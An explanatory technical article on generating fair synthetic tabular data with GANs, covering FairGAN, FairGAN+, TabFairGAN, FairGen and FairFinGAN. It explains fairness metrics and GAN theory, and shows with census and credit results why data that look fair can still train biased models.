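# Removing sensitive patterns from training data with GAN-generated synthetic data, and how it fails

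## What is a sensitive pattern, and why try to remove it with a GAN?

Training data often contain statistical dependences that the data's user does not want a model to learn. Such a dependence is a sensitive pattern when it links a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to the other features or the outcome. For example, income is correlated with sex in census data, and loan approvals may be correlated with ethnicity in a bank's files. One family of methods for removing these patterns uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce artificial records resembling real ones. Developers adjust the GAN's training to weaken the unwanted dependence, then use the artificial records in place of the originals.

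Whether a dependence counts as sensitive is a judgement about its use and can't be determined from the data alone. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the example of a car insurer whose male customers have had more accidents. If the insurer turns away people with several accidents, it turns away more men, and Kamiran and Calders find that acceptable because the accident count explains the difference. Most of the methods below try to remove the whole dependence, including any part that a factor like accident count explains.

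### Why deleting the column is not enough

The usual notation splits a dataset into three parts. S is the protected attribute, Y is the label (the decision or outcome a model should predict), and X is everything else. In the simplest setting S and Y each take two values. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the problem with ten job applicants:

| Sex (S) | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Hired (Y) |
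|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| M | Native | University | Board | Yes |
| M | Native | High school | Board | Yes |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | No |
| F | Native | High school | Education | No |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | No |
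| F | Native | High school | Board | Yes |

Four of the five men got a job and two of the five women did, a gap of 40 percentage points. Suppose the employer deletes the sex column and trains a model on the rest. All three applicants for education jobs are women, and all three failed. A model that rejects education applicants and accepts everyone else therefore reproduces nine of the ten decisions. It accepts all five men and two of the five women, so its gap is 60 points, wider than the gap in the records, even though it was never given anyone's sex.

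Job type is a proxy here, meaning a feature that is not the protected attribute but predicts it. Real data contain many proxies, and an obvious one in hiring is the first name. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias on the job site Jobindex, used the first names of about 600,000 people who had stated their gender to infer the gender of other job seekers. The method could classify 94.5% of people, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken guesses) of 99.25 out of 100. The study inferred gender to measure bias, but a model trained on CVs could use the same link between name and gender.

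Other proxies are harder to spot. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, where a combination of features reveals a sensitive attribute that no single feature does. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call these redundant encodings and point out that they can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows they exist. The best-known example is redlining, the denial of financial services to neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly poor or people of colour.

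How much deleting the protected attribute helps depends on how strong its proxies are. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on several datasets with and without the attribute. One was the Census Income data, also known as Adult, which cover 48,842 people and label whether each earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The gap between men and women in the tree's predictions was 16.48 percentage points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. One of the remaining columns distinguishes husbands from wives. On Dutch census data from 2001, deletion cut the gap roughly in half, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

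### Measuring the pattern

The gap in the hiring table has a standard name, the risk difference. Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, an early proposal for generating fair data with a GAN, define it as

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0),$$

the rate of positive outcomes in one group minus the rate in the other. A risk difference of zero is demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity. Both measures apply either to the labels in a dataset or to a model's predictions, and the two can differ: in the example above the records have a risk difference of 0.4 and the model trained on them 0.6.

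Parity is a limited notion of fairness. Dwork and colleagues observe that a company can satisfy it while choosing the wrong people, for instance by picking members of one group at random and members of the other on merit. The selection rates match, but qualified people in the first group lose out, and the group builds up a bad track record that seems to justify treating it worse later.

Two further terms come from American discrimination law. Disparate treatment is intended or direct discrimination, and in this literature it means using S itself to make decisions. Disparate impact occurs when a procedure that looks neutral produces widely different outcomes for different groups, and here it means discrimination through proxies. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) traces the second idea to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court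 stopped a company from selecting workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, which both correlated with race. Disparate impact is not illegal in itself, since an employer can plead business necessity. As a rule of thumb, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission checks whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. In the hiring table, this ratio is 50%.

Deleting the S column rules out disparate treatment by the model. To detect the potential for disparate impact, Feldman and colleagues turn the problem around and ask how well someone could predict S from X. Their yardstick is the balanced error rate, the average of the predictor's error rates on the two groups:

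$$\text{BER} = \frac{P(\hat{S}=0 \mid S=1) + P(\hat{S}=1 \mid S=0)}{2},$$

where Ŝ is the guess. A value of 0.5 is chance. Averaging by group matters because in a dataset that is 90% male, always guessing "man" gives an ordinary error rate of only 10%, but a balanced error rate of 0.5. In the hiring table, guessing "woman" for education applicants and "man" for everyone else makes no errors on the men and misses two of the five women, so the balanced error rate is 0.2.

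The two measures are related. If we read any model's decisions as guesses about sex, with "accept" meaning "man" and "reject" meaning "woman", the balanced error rate of those guesses is (1 − d)/2, where d is the model's risk difference. The model above has d = 0.6, which gives 0.2 again. So if no predictor can recover S from X with a balanced error rate below 0.45, no model that uses X alone can have a risk difference above 0.1 on those data, whatever label it learns. This is the theoretical reason for altering the features as well as the labels. However, the guarantee depends on how thoroughly we search for a predictor, because a better classifier may find a dependence that a weaker one missed. On the real Adult data, Xu and Zhang needed only a simple linear classifier to reach a balanced error rate of 0.1538.

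### How a GAN learns, and why it copies the bias

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method that these proposals build on. The first network, the generator G, receives a vector of random numbers z and turns it into an artificial record. The second, the discriminator D, receives a record that may be real or artificial and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pits them against each other over a single quantity:

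$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

In this formula, x stands for a whole record. The first term is large when D gives real records a high probability, and the second is large when D gives artificial records a low probability. Training alternates between one or more steps that adjust the discriminator D to raise the total and one step that adjusts the generator G to lower it. The generator never receives a real record. It gets all its information about the data through the discriminator, whose gradient shows how to change an artificial record so that it scores as more real.

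The mathematics shows where this ends in the ideal case. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where p_g is the distribution of the generator's output. If some kind of record is three times as common in the real data as in the output, the best discriminator gives it 0.75. Putting this back into the objective leaves the generator with the task of minimising −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. So the optimum is an exact copy of the data distribution, at which point the discriminator outputs one half for everything.

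For a table that includes S, the data distribution is the joint distribution of X, Y and S. That distribution includes the 80% and 40% hiring rates and the fact that only women apply for education jobs. If a generator lost either pattern, a good discriminator could tell its records from real ones, and further training would restore the pattern. A perfect copy of biased data is therefore as biased as the original. Xu and Zhang's measurements come close to this, with a risk difference of 0.1989 in the real Adult data and 0.1798 in data from an ordinary GAN.

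Real GANs copy their training data imperfectly, so the small shortfall is not evidence of a repair. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the convergence proof assumes training can adjust the two functions directly. In practice, training adjusts the parameters of neural networks, and the proof does not apply to them. Some GANs also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of record found in its training data.

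Most methods that try to remove a pattern also need some control over what the generator makes. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) provides this control by giving both networks an extra input, the condition. The generator must then produce a record that fits the condition, and the discriminator judges whether the record is realistic given that condition. Mirza and Osindero used the digits 0 to 9 as conditions and generated handwritten images of whichever digit they specified. With S as the condition, a user can request a woman's record or a man's. A designer can then compare the records generated for each group and penalise the differences, as FairGAN does. Conditioning alone does not weaken the sensitive pattern, because a generator that has learned the hiring table well will still produce women's records with a 40% hiring rate and men's with an 80% rate.

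### Three aims that are easy to confuse

*Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) classifies the uses of synthetic data by their input and intended output. To make data fair, the user supplies biased data and a definition of fairness, and wants records that no longer depend on S, which means deliberately departing from the real distribution.

Balancing group sizes is a different task from removing a sensitive pattern. In balancing, the user has too few records from some group and wants more of the same kind, so that a model has enough examples to learn from. Data can have either problem without the other. The hiring table has five men and five women but a 40-point gap in hiring rates. A company that hired 60% of its 900 male applicants and 60% of its 100 female applicants has no such gap, but its records are severely imbalanced.

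Protecting privacy is a different aim from removing a sensitive pattern. A hospital that cannot share its patients' records may want artificial ones that follow the real distribution as closely as possible without disclosing anything about an individual. Those records would keep the sensitive pattern, because it is part of the distribution. And a generator that removes the pattern may still memorise a patient's record and reproduce it. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) warn in *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, that standard GANs produce neither private nor unbiased data, and that each property needs its own techniques, such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can affect the output. The two aims can also conflict, because hiding each individual's contribution tends to hide small groups as well, which can leave minorities under-represented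 in the synthetic data.

### What synthetic data promised over older repairs

Researchers could repair biased training data before GANs existed, using methods simple enough to carry out by hand. Kamiran and Calders' relabelling method, massaging, ranks the applicants by how likely they seem to be hired, then changes the label of the highest-ranked rejected woman to "hired" and that of the lowest-ranked hired man to "rejected". In the table above, one such swap is enough to give both groups a hiring rate of three in five. Reweighing keeps every label and changes how much each record counts. Each hired woman gets a weight of 1.5, each rejected woman 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and the rejected man 2, which makes sex and outcome statistically independent.

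Neither method changes X, so the proxies remain and S is as predictable as before, which was Xu and Zhang's main objection. Feldman and colleagues had shown how to alter the features themselves, but their procedure worked only on numerical columns, not categorical ones such as job type and marital status. A GAN could rewrite both kinds of feature together with the label, and it could produce as many records as a user wanted where the original data were scarce. Jordon and colleagues add that a company could create one de-biased dataset and train all its models on it instead of correcting each model separately.

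Some of these advantages are not unique to GANs. Relabelled or reweighted data can also be used to train many models, which Kamiran and Calders present as a strength of their approach. Because a GAN is more complex than these older methods, anyone proposing one needs to show that the added complexity is justified. Xu and Zhang did not compare FairGAN with the older methods, arguing that relabelling cannot remove disparate impact and that Feldman and colleagues' repair handles only numbers. But a model does not necessarily use proxies that are left in its training data. When Kamiran and Calders duplicated and dropped selected records near the border between acceptance and rejection, a decision tree trained on the result had a gap of 3.32 points on untouched census records, down from 16.48, and its accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%.

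The idea of generating fair data with GANs took shape around 2018, when they dominated the field. In 2022, Jordon and colleagues still called them the most popular generative models. Diffusion models and language models now compete with them and, according to the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), outperform CTGAN, a widely used GAN for generating tables. But *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) notes that the leading diffusion models for tables also inherit any bias in their training data.

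## How does a GAN learn to generate records that do not reveal a protected attribute?

An ordinary GAN copies any dependence in its training data that its discriminator can detect. To weaken a dependence, a designer has to add something to training that counteracts it. The most common addition is an adversary, a network trained to predict the protected attribute S from the generated records while the generator is trained to make those predictions fail. In 2018, Xu and Zhang used this idea for tables in FairGAN, and Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues proposed a similar method for images in *Fairness GAN*.

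FairGAN has four goals. The generated records should keep the real relationship between features and label, and the label should not depend on the protected attribute S. Models trained on these records should predict accurately for real people, and their predictions should show no risk difference between groups. The last goal is the hardest, because real people's records still contain all the proxies for S.

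### FairGAN's two discriminators

FairGAN first draws a value s of the protected attribute, in the same proportions as in the real data. The generator takes s and a vector of random numbers z, and outputs the features x and the label y. In the hiring example from the previous section, if s is female, the generator might output the record of a university graduate who applied for a healthcare job and was rejected. Because s is an input, the sex of each artificial record is always known.

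Two discriminators then evaluate the output. The first, D₁, works like the discriminator in a conditional GAN. It receives complete records (x, y, s), some real and some generated, and estimates the probability that each is real. The second, D₂, is the adversary. It receives only generated records, without s, and estimates the probability that the generator made each one for the group s = 1. If all the generated applicants with education jobs are women, D₂ learns to predict "woman" for every such applicant. Training then uses D₂'s gradient to adjust the generator so that this prediction becomes less accurate, for instance by producing some male applicants with education jobs.

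The whole system plays over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_{D_1, D_2} \; V_1(G, D_1) + \lambda V_2(G, D_2),$$

$$V_1 = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{data}}(x,y,s)}[\log D_1(x,y,s)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x,y,s)}[\log(1 - D_1(x,y,s))],$$

$$V_2 = \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x,y \mid s=1)}[\log D_2(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x,y \mid s=0)}[\log(1 - D_2(x,y))].$$

The weight λ sets how much hiding S matters compared with realism. At λ = 0, FairGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN. Since D₂ can use every feature and the label, FairGAN works against all dependence on S, including any part that a user might consider justified. (DECAF, a GAN built on a causal diagram, instead lets the user choose which dependences to remove.)

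Categorical columns need an extra step because a GAN learns from how a small change in a record would alter the discriminator's score, and no small change turns "education" into "board". FairGAN uses a method from medGAN, an earlier GAN for patient records. Before the adversarial training starts, an autoencoder learns to convert real records into a continuous code and back again. After that, only the second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, is needed. The generator produces a code, and the decoder turns it into a record. Because the decoder has learned from biased records and may reintroduce their bias, FairGAN keeps adjusting it along with the generator.

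Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of real records and a batch of generated ones, and adjust D₁ to tell them apart.
2. Adjust the generator and decoder so that D₁ does worse.
3. Draw one batch of generated records for each group.
4. Adjust D₂ to tell the two groups apart.
5. Adjust the generator and decoder again, this time so that D₂ does worse.

Xu and Zhang trained the autoencoder for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then ran 2,000 epochs with D₁ alone and another 2,000 with both discriminators. The generator therefore first learned to copy the biased data, then unlearned part of what it had copied.

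### Why realism and fairness pull apart

The theory of ordinary GANs extends to FairGAN, and it shows exactly where the two aims conflict. The result uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log \frac{P}{M}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log \frac{Q}{M}\right].$$

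It ranges from zero, for identical distributions, to log 2, for distributions with nothing in common.

The best discriminator between P and Q outputs P/(P + Q), as in the previous section, and this equals P/2M. Putting it into the discriminator's objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log \frac{P}{2M}\right] + \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log \frac{Q}{2M}\right] = 2\,\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) - \log 4.$$

Both of FairGAN's discriminators have a task of this kind. For D₁, the two distributions are the real and generated records, and for D₂ they are the generated records of the two groups. Adding the two results, with weight λ on the second, leaves the generator with the task of minimising

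$$-(1+\lambda)\log 4 \;+\; 2\,\text{JSD}\big(P_{\text{data}}(x,y,s) \,\|\, P_G(x,y,s)\big) \;+\; 2\lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(P_G(x,y \mid s{=}1) \,\|\, P_G(x,y \mid s{=}0)\big).$$

Xu and Zhang incorrectly give the constant as −(2 + λ) log 4. The error does not affect their argument, because the constant does not depend on the generator.

The first divergence is zero only if the generator reproduces the real distribution of each group, and the second is zero only if the two generated groups have the same distribution. Both can be zero at once only if the two real groups already had the same distribution, in which case there was no pattern to remove. With biased data, training has to trade one divergence against the other, and λ sets the balance between them.

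We can calculate the compromise for the hiring table, with its rates of 80% for men and 40% for women, if we keep only sex and outcome. With λ = 1, the total is lowest when the generated rates are about 65% and 57%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 8. With λ = 10, the gap is about 1 point. Even a perfectly trained FairGAN would leave some gap for any finite λ. Starting from exact parity, a small step back towards the real rates improves realism in proportion to the size of the step, but raises the second divergence only in proportion to the square of that size, so a small enough step always lowers the total.

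Xu and Zhang illustrate the method with a toy dataset that has a single feature x. In one group x follows a bell curve centred on 1, and in the other a bell curve centred on 3, so x almost gives away the group. After training, FairGAN generated a single bell-shaped distribution for each group, with similar means, and x no longer revealed which group a record belonged to. (A naive baseline that attached the group label at random kept both original humps.)

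This picture differs from the optimum in the theorem. The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores how far apart two values are, so a value halfway between 1 and 3, which hardly anyone in the real data has, scores no better for being close to both. With λ = 1, the formula is lowest when each group has both humps, with roughly 60% of its records near its own original centre and 40% near the other group's. The trained networks reached a different solution, which can happen because the theory covers only ideal functions.

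### FairGAN on the census data

The main test used the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute and income as the label. Xu and Zhang trained FairGAN with λ = 1 and generated five datasets, each as large as the original. The risk difference in the labels was 0.199 in the real data and averaged 0.041 across the generated datasets.

To test whether the generated features still revealed sex, an attacker was trained to predict it from them. Unlike the adversary D₂, the attacker was trained after the generator was finished, so the generator could not adapt to it. The balanced error rate rose from 0.154 on real records to 0.386 on generated ones, still short of 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, a model using the generated features could therefore still have a risk difference as high as 0.23. The attacker was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that adds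 up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A more flexible attacker might have found combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, so 0.386 is best read as an upper limit on how well sex was hidden.

The most useful test trains a model on generated records and judges it on real people. Xu and Zhang did this with three kinds of classifier, none of which received the sex column:

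| Classifier | Risk difference: trained on real data | Trained on ordinary GAN's data | Trained on FairGAN's data | Accuracy: trained on real data | Trained on ordinary GAN's data | Trained on FairGAN's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.046 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.822 |
| SVM with curved boundaries | 0.179 | 0.162 | 0.053 | 0.843 | 0.834 | 0.818 |
| Decision tree | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.075 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.804 |

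FairGAN removed about three quarters of the linear SVM's risk difference and half of the decision tree's, but the results varied a lot between the five generated datasets. The standard deviation was 0.042 for the linear SVM and 0.064 for the tree, almost as large as the averages. Someone who trains FairGAN once could get a dataset that is much better or worse than the averages in the table.

The linear model lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. About 1.1 points came from using GAN data at all, since training on the ordinary GAN's data reduced accuracy by the same amount, and the other 1.4 came from hiding sex. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn 50,000 dollars or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is already right about 75% of the time and has a risk difference of zero. The 2.5-point loss is roughly a quarter of the linear model's original advantage over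 that baseline.

As Xu and Zhang raised λ from 0 to 2, the risk difference fell steadily, both in the data and in a linear model tested on real people, while accuracy declined slightly. The distance between the real and generated distributions barely changed, but this measure was not very sensitive. It gave 0.0198 for the ordinary GAN, 0.0208 for FairGAN, and only 0.0227 for the baseline that assigned sex at random.

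### FairGAN+: training the classifier at the same time

FairGAN changes the data but does not constrain the model later trained on them. A year later, Xu and Zhang acknowledged that fair data cannot guarantee a fair model. They also pointed to definitions of fairness that depend on a model's mistakes, which a dataset alone cannot satisfy. Equality of odds requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. For example, among people who earn over 50,000 dollars, the model should correctly identify the same share of men as of women. Equality of opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

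FairGAN+ adds a classifier and a third discriminator, D₃. The classifier learns to predict y from x, using both real and generated records. D₃ learns to predict S from the classifier's prediction, and the classifier learns to make D₃ fail. For demographic parity, D₃ receives only the classifier's prediction. For equality of odds, it also receives the true label, so the classifier's predictions must not reveal S among people with positive labels or among those with negative labels. A second weight, μ, plays the same role for the classifier as λ does for the generator.

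Xu and Zhang compared logistic regression models (another kind of linear classifier) on the real Adult data:

| Model | Risk difference | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 0.183 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.845 |
| Trained on FairGAN's data | 0.090 | 0.147 | 0.036 | 0.826 |
| FairGAN+, for demographic parity | 0.014 | not reported | not reported | 0.818 |
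| FairGAN+, for equality of odds | not reported | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.822 |

The second row comes from a new test of the original FairGAN, and its results are worse than those in the first row. The risk difference of 0.090 is about twice the linear SVM's and exceeds the 0.05 that Xu and Zhang use as their threshold for discrimination. Hiding sex in the records made the selection rates more equal, but the gap in true positive rates was wider than for the model trained on real data, which means high-earning women became even less likely than high-earning men to be correctly classified as high earners.

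FairGAN+ did much better on both counts, but the improvement seems to come from the classifier and not from better data. The balanced error rate for guessing sex from the generated features was 0.387, almost the same as FairGAN's 0.386, and it was lower, at 0.321, in the version for equality of odds. The labels had a smaller risk difference, 0.011 compared with 0.041, but FairGAN+ draws the label and the protected attribute independently before it generates the features. A baseline that drew them the same way, without a fairness discriminator, reached 0.012.

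This weakens the case for a single fair dataset that can be used to train any number of models. The near-zero risk difference reported for FairGAN+ is that of the one classifier that took part in its training. Xu and Zhang did not test whether a new model trained separately on FairGAN+'s records would be fairer than one trained on FairGAN's.

### TabFairGAN: a penalty instead of an adversary

Every extra discriminator is another network that training has to keep in balance with the rest. *TabFairGAN* (Rajabi and Garibay, 2021) drops the extra discriminator and instead adds the risk difference to the generator's loss, which training minimises.

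TabFairGAN is a Wasserstein GAN, a variant designed to make training more stable and mode collapse less common. It replaces the discriminator with a critic C, which gives each record a score instead of a probability. The score can change only so quickly between similar records. Under this limit, the largest possible gap between the average scores of real and generated records equals the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For categorical columns, TabFairGAN uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to picking one category, so it needs no autoencoder.

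Training has two phases. In the first, the generator learns only to raise the critic's scores for its records. In the second, its loss becomes

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(\hat{x}, \hat{y}, \hat{s})\big] \;-\; \lambda_f \Big( \mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid \hat{s}=0] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid \hat{s}=1] \Big),$$

where hats mark generated values and s = 0 is the disadvantaged group. The bracket is the risk difference with its sign reversed. Minimising the loss therefore raises the rate of positive labels in the disadvantaged group and lowers it in the other.

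Because the penalty in this formula has no absolute value, the loss still falls if the formerly disadvantaged group's rate rises above the other group's. Only the critic and the end of training limit this overshoot, so the user has to find a suitable λ_f and a suitable length for the second phase on each dataset. Rajabi and Garibay used a λ_f of 0.5 with 30 epochs for Adult, and 2.5 with 20 epochs for a survey of law students.

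The other feature is that the penalty involves only the label and the protected attribute. FairGAN's adversary penalises any feature that gives away S, whereas TabFairGAN's loss puts no direct pressure on proxies. Rajabi and Garibay's results on four datasets show the consequence. The last three columns concern decision trees tested on real records:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Risk difference in real data | In generated data | Of a tree trained on generated data | Accuracy: trained on real data | Trained on generated data |
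|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.816 | 0.773 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.879 | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 | 0.903 | 0.860 |
| Law school, race | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.854 | 0.847 |

The generated labels are close to parity in all four cases, but the trees' predictions are not. The clearest case is COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants and the scores that a commercial system gave them for their risk of reoffending. Rajabi and Garibay traced the remaining gap to a column that records each defendant's level of supervision, which has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score. Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues later re-tested TabFairGAN and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*.

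### FairGen: removing records before training

Another way to avoid a complicated GAN is to repair the data first and then train any generator on the repaired data. *FairGen* (Chaudhary, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) argues for this because FairGAN and FairGAN+ require users to tune several networks together and have extra discriminators that are difficult to transfer to other GANs.

FairGen looks for pairs of similar people who received different outcomes. It takes everyone from the privileged group with a favourable outcome and everyone from the other group with an unfavourable one, and measures the similarity of every pair across the two sets. In hiring data, a closely matched pair would be a hired man and a rejected woman with nearly the same qualifications. FairGen treats such records as the source of the bias, so it deletes the 1%, 2% or 3% of each set with the closest matches and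 trains a generator on the remaining data.

Chaudhary and colleagues tried this with three generators on the Adult and German credit data, and tested the resulting models on real records. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 is parity. They conclude that removal makes the models fairer, but their figures are mixed. With CTGAN, the ratio for sex on Adult was 0.89 without removal, and 0.91, 0.87 and 0.95 after removing 1%, 2% and 3%. When they compared subgroups defined by both sex and race, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest fell from 0.75 without removal to 0.55 at 1% and 0.42 at 2%, then rose to 0.80 at 3%. On the German data, one generator's ratio fell from 0.99 without removal to 0.85 at both 1% and 2%.

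Such swings may be mostly noise, but Chaudhary and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between repeated runs, so readers cannot check. The models were also weak. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, was between 0.46 and 0.65, and guessing gives 0.5. A model that has learned little about income has also learned little about the link between income and sex, so a ratio near 1 is not much of an achievement. FairGen is practical because it works with any generator and adds no networks. But it leaves at least 97% of the records in each set untouched, with all their proxies, and there is little evidence that this is enough.

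### FairFinGAN: borrowing a classifier's judgement

The most recent of these variants combines TabFairGAN's penalty with FairGAN+'s attention to predictions. Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues (2026), in *FairFinGAN*, designed it for financial data such as credit records, which banks can rarely share. They first train a small neural network on the real data to predict the label, and then leave it unchanged. A Wasserstein GAN trains for 150 epochs to imitate the data. During the last 50, the fixed classifier makes a prediction for every generated record, and the generator's loss includes the gap between the groups:

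$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}[C] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{fair}} \,\Big|\, \mathbb{E}[h \mid \hat{s}=0] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \hat{s}=1] \,\Big|,$$

where h is the classifier's prediction. A second version adds up the gaps among records with positive labels and among those with negative labels, which corresponds to equality of odds.

With the absolute value, the penalty no longer rewards overshooting. Because the classifier h depends on the features, the penalty also pushes the generator to change proxies that h uses. But the statistical parity version ignores the generated labels, which a new model will learn from. The generator can keep the penalty low under the fixed classifier while those labels drift.

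Le Quy and colleagues measured the risk difference, which is one group's rate of positive labels minus the other's, in five real datasets and their synthetic versions. Its sign shows which group has the higher rate.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Real data | CTGAN | TabFairGAN | FairFinGAN, parity | FairFinGAN, equality of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.199 | 0.147 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.199 |
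| Adult, race | 0.104 | 0.067 | −0.753 | −0.653 | 0.004 |
| Credit card, sex | 0.034 | −0.035 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Credit card, age | −0.056 | 0.049 | −0.097 | −0.008 | −0.168 |
| German credit, sex | 0.075 | 0.024 | −0.058 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Credit scoring, sex | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.060 | −0.051 | 0.002 |
| Credit scoring, age | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.034 | 0.085 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.292 | 0.287 |

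The parity version produced labels that were closer to parity than those in the real data in six of the eight cases. The same was true of CTGAN, which is not designed for fairness, although its gaps were usually larger. FairFinGAN barely changed the gap in the Dutch census data, where it is widest.

The penalties can go badly wrong, as the row for race in Adult shows. In the real data, the advantaged group's rate of high incomes is 10 percentage points above the other group's. In TabFairGAN's output, the order is reversed and the gap is 75 points. Its signed penalty permits this overshoot. Rajabi and Garibay had tuned their settings for sex, and Le Quy and colleagues used the default settings for race as well. FairFinGAN's parity version overshot by almost as much, even though its penalty uses an absolute value. This is possible because the penalty applies to the fixed classifier's predictions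 and does not constrain the generated labels.

Le Quy and colleagues also trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, and concluded that FairFinGAN improves fairness without a significant loss of usefulness. However, some of the fairest results come from classifiers that had learned almost nothing. On the parity version of the Dutch data, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar records) had a risk difference of only −0.002, but its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing, because the two outcomes are almost equally common. The decision trees trained on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, give a more informative comparison. Compared with CTGAN, FairFinGAN's parity version lowered the risk difference by about one percentage point, from 0.144 to 0.132, but it also lowered accuracy by almost five points, from 81.8% to 77.1%.

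Even these figures may not hold for real applicants. Le Quy and colleagues evaluated the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on four fifths of a dataset and predicts the rest, and they describe no separate test on real records. On the Dutch data, a neural network scored 85.1% with the equality-of-odds version and 80.2% with the original data. A synthetic dataset can easily be more predictable than the real one it imitates, so the higher score probably means that the network was tested on synthetic records.

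## Why can synthetic data that look fair still train an unfair model?

TabFairGAN generated labels close to parity between groups on four datasets, but decision trees trained on its output still favoured one group in predictions for real people.

Suppose a company has the records of 100 women and 100 men who applied for a job. 80 of the women and 20 of the men have a career gap, and the company hired exactly the people without one. It therefore hired 20% of the women and 80% of the men, a risk difference of 0.6.

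Now suppose an analyst randomly shuffles the 200 entries in the sex column. The company hired half of all applicants, so the shuffled table shows a hiring rate of about 50% for each sex and a risk difference close to zero. But the other two columns haven't changed, so everyone without a career gap still has the label "hired", and everyone with one has the label "rejected". A model trained on this table learns the rule "no gap, hire". When the company applies that rule to real applicants like the original ones, it selects 80% of the men and 20% of the women, just as before.

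Further tests on the shuffled table would not reveal the problem. On held-out shuffled records, the model accepts about half of each sex. Predicting the shuffled sex from the career gap gives a balanced error rate of about 0.5, which is no better than chance, but the rate is 0.2 when predicting the applicants' real sex.

### Shuffling on the census data

Xu and Zhang ran essentially this experiment on the Adult data to show why FairGAN needs its more complicated design. They built two naive baselines. For the first, they trained an ordinary GAN on only the features and the label, then assigned each generated record a sex at random. The second has two discriminators, as FairGAN does, but the one that distinguishes real from synthetic records never receives the sex column. At its theoretical optimum, this second baseline gives both sexes the same distribution, the average of the real men's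 and the real women's, which amounts to shuffling the sex column.

The table compares them with an ordinary GAN and FairGAN. The last two columns give the risk difference of a linear support vector machine trained on each synthetic dataset without the sex column.

| Training data | Risk difference in the labels | Of the model, tested on synthetic records | Of the model, tested on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
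| Ordinary GAN | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.171 |
| Baseline 1: sex assigned at random | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.158 |
| Baseline 2: realism judged without sex | 0.0062 | 0.0073 | 0.158 |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

The first baseline looks fairest on the synthetic data, where its labels and its model's predictions are both closest to parity. On real people, however, the model's risk difference is almost ninety times as large, and only slightly smaller than the ordinary GAN's. FairGAN looks less fair than both baselines on synthetic records but is much fairer on real ones. The two other kinds of classifier showed the same pattern, with risk differences between 0.15 and 0.16 for the baselines on real records.

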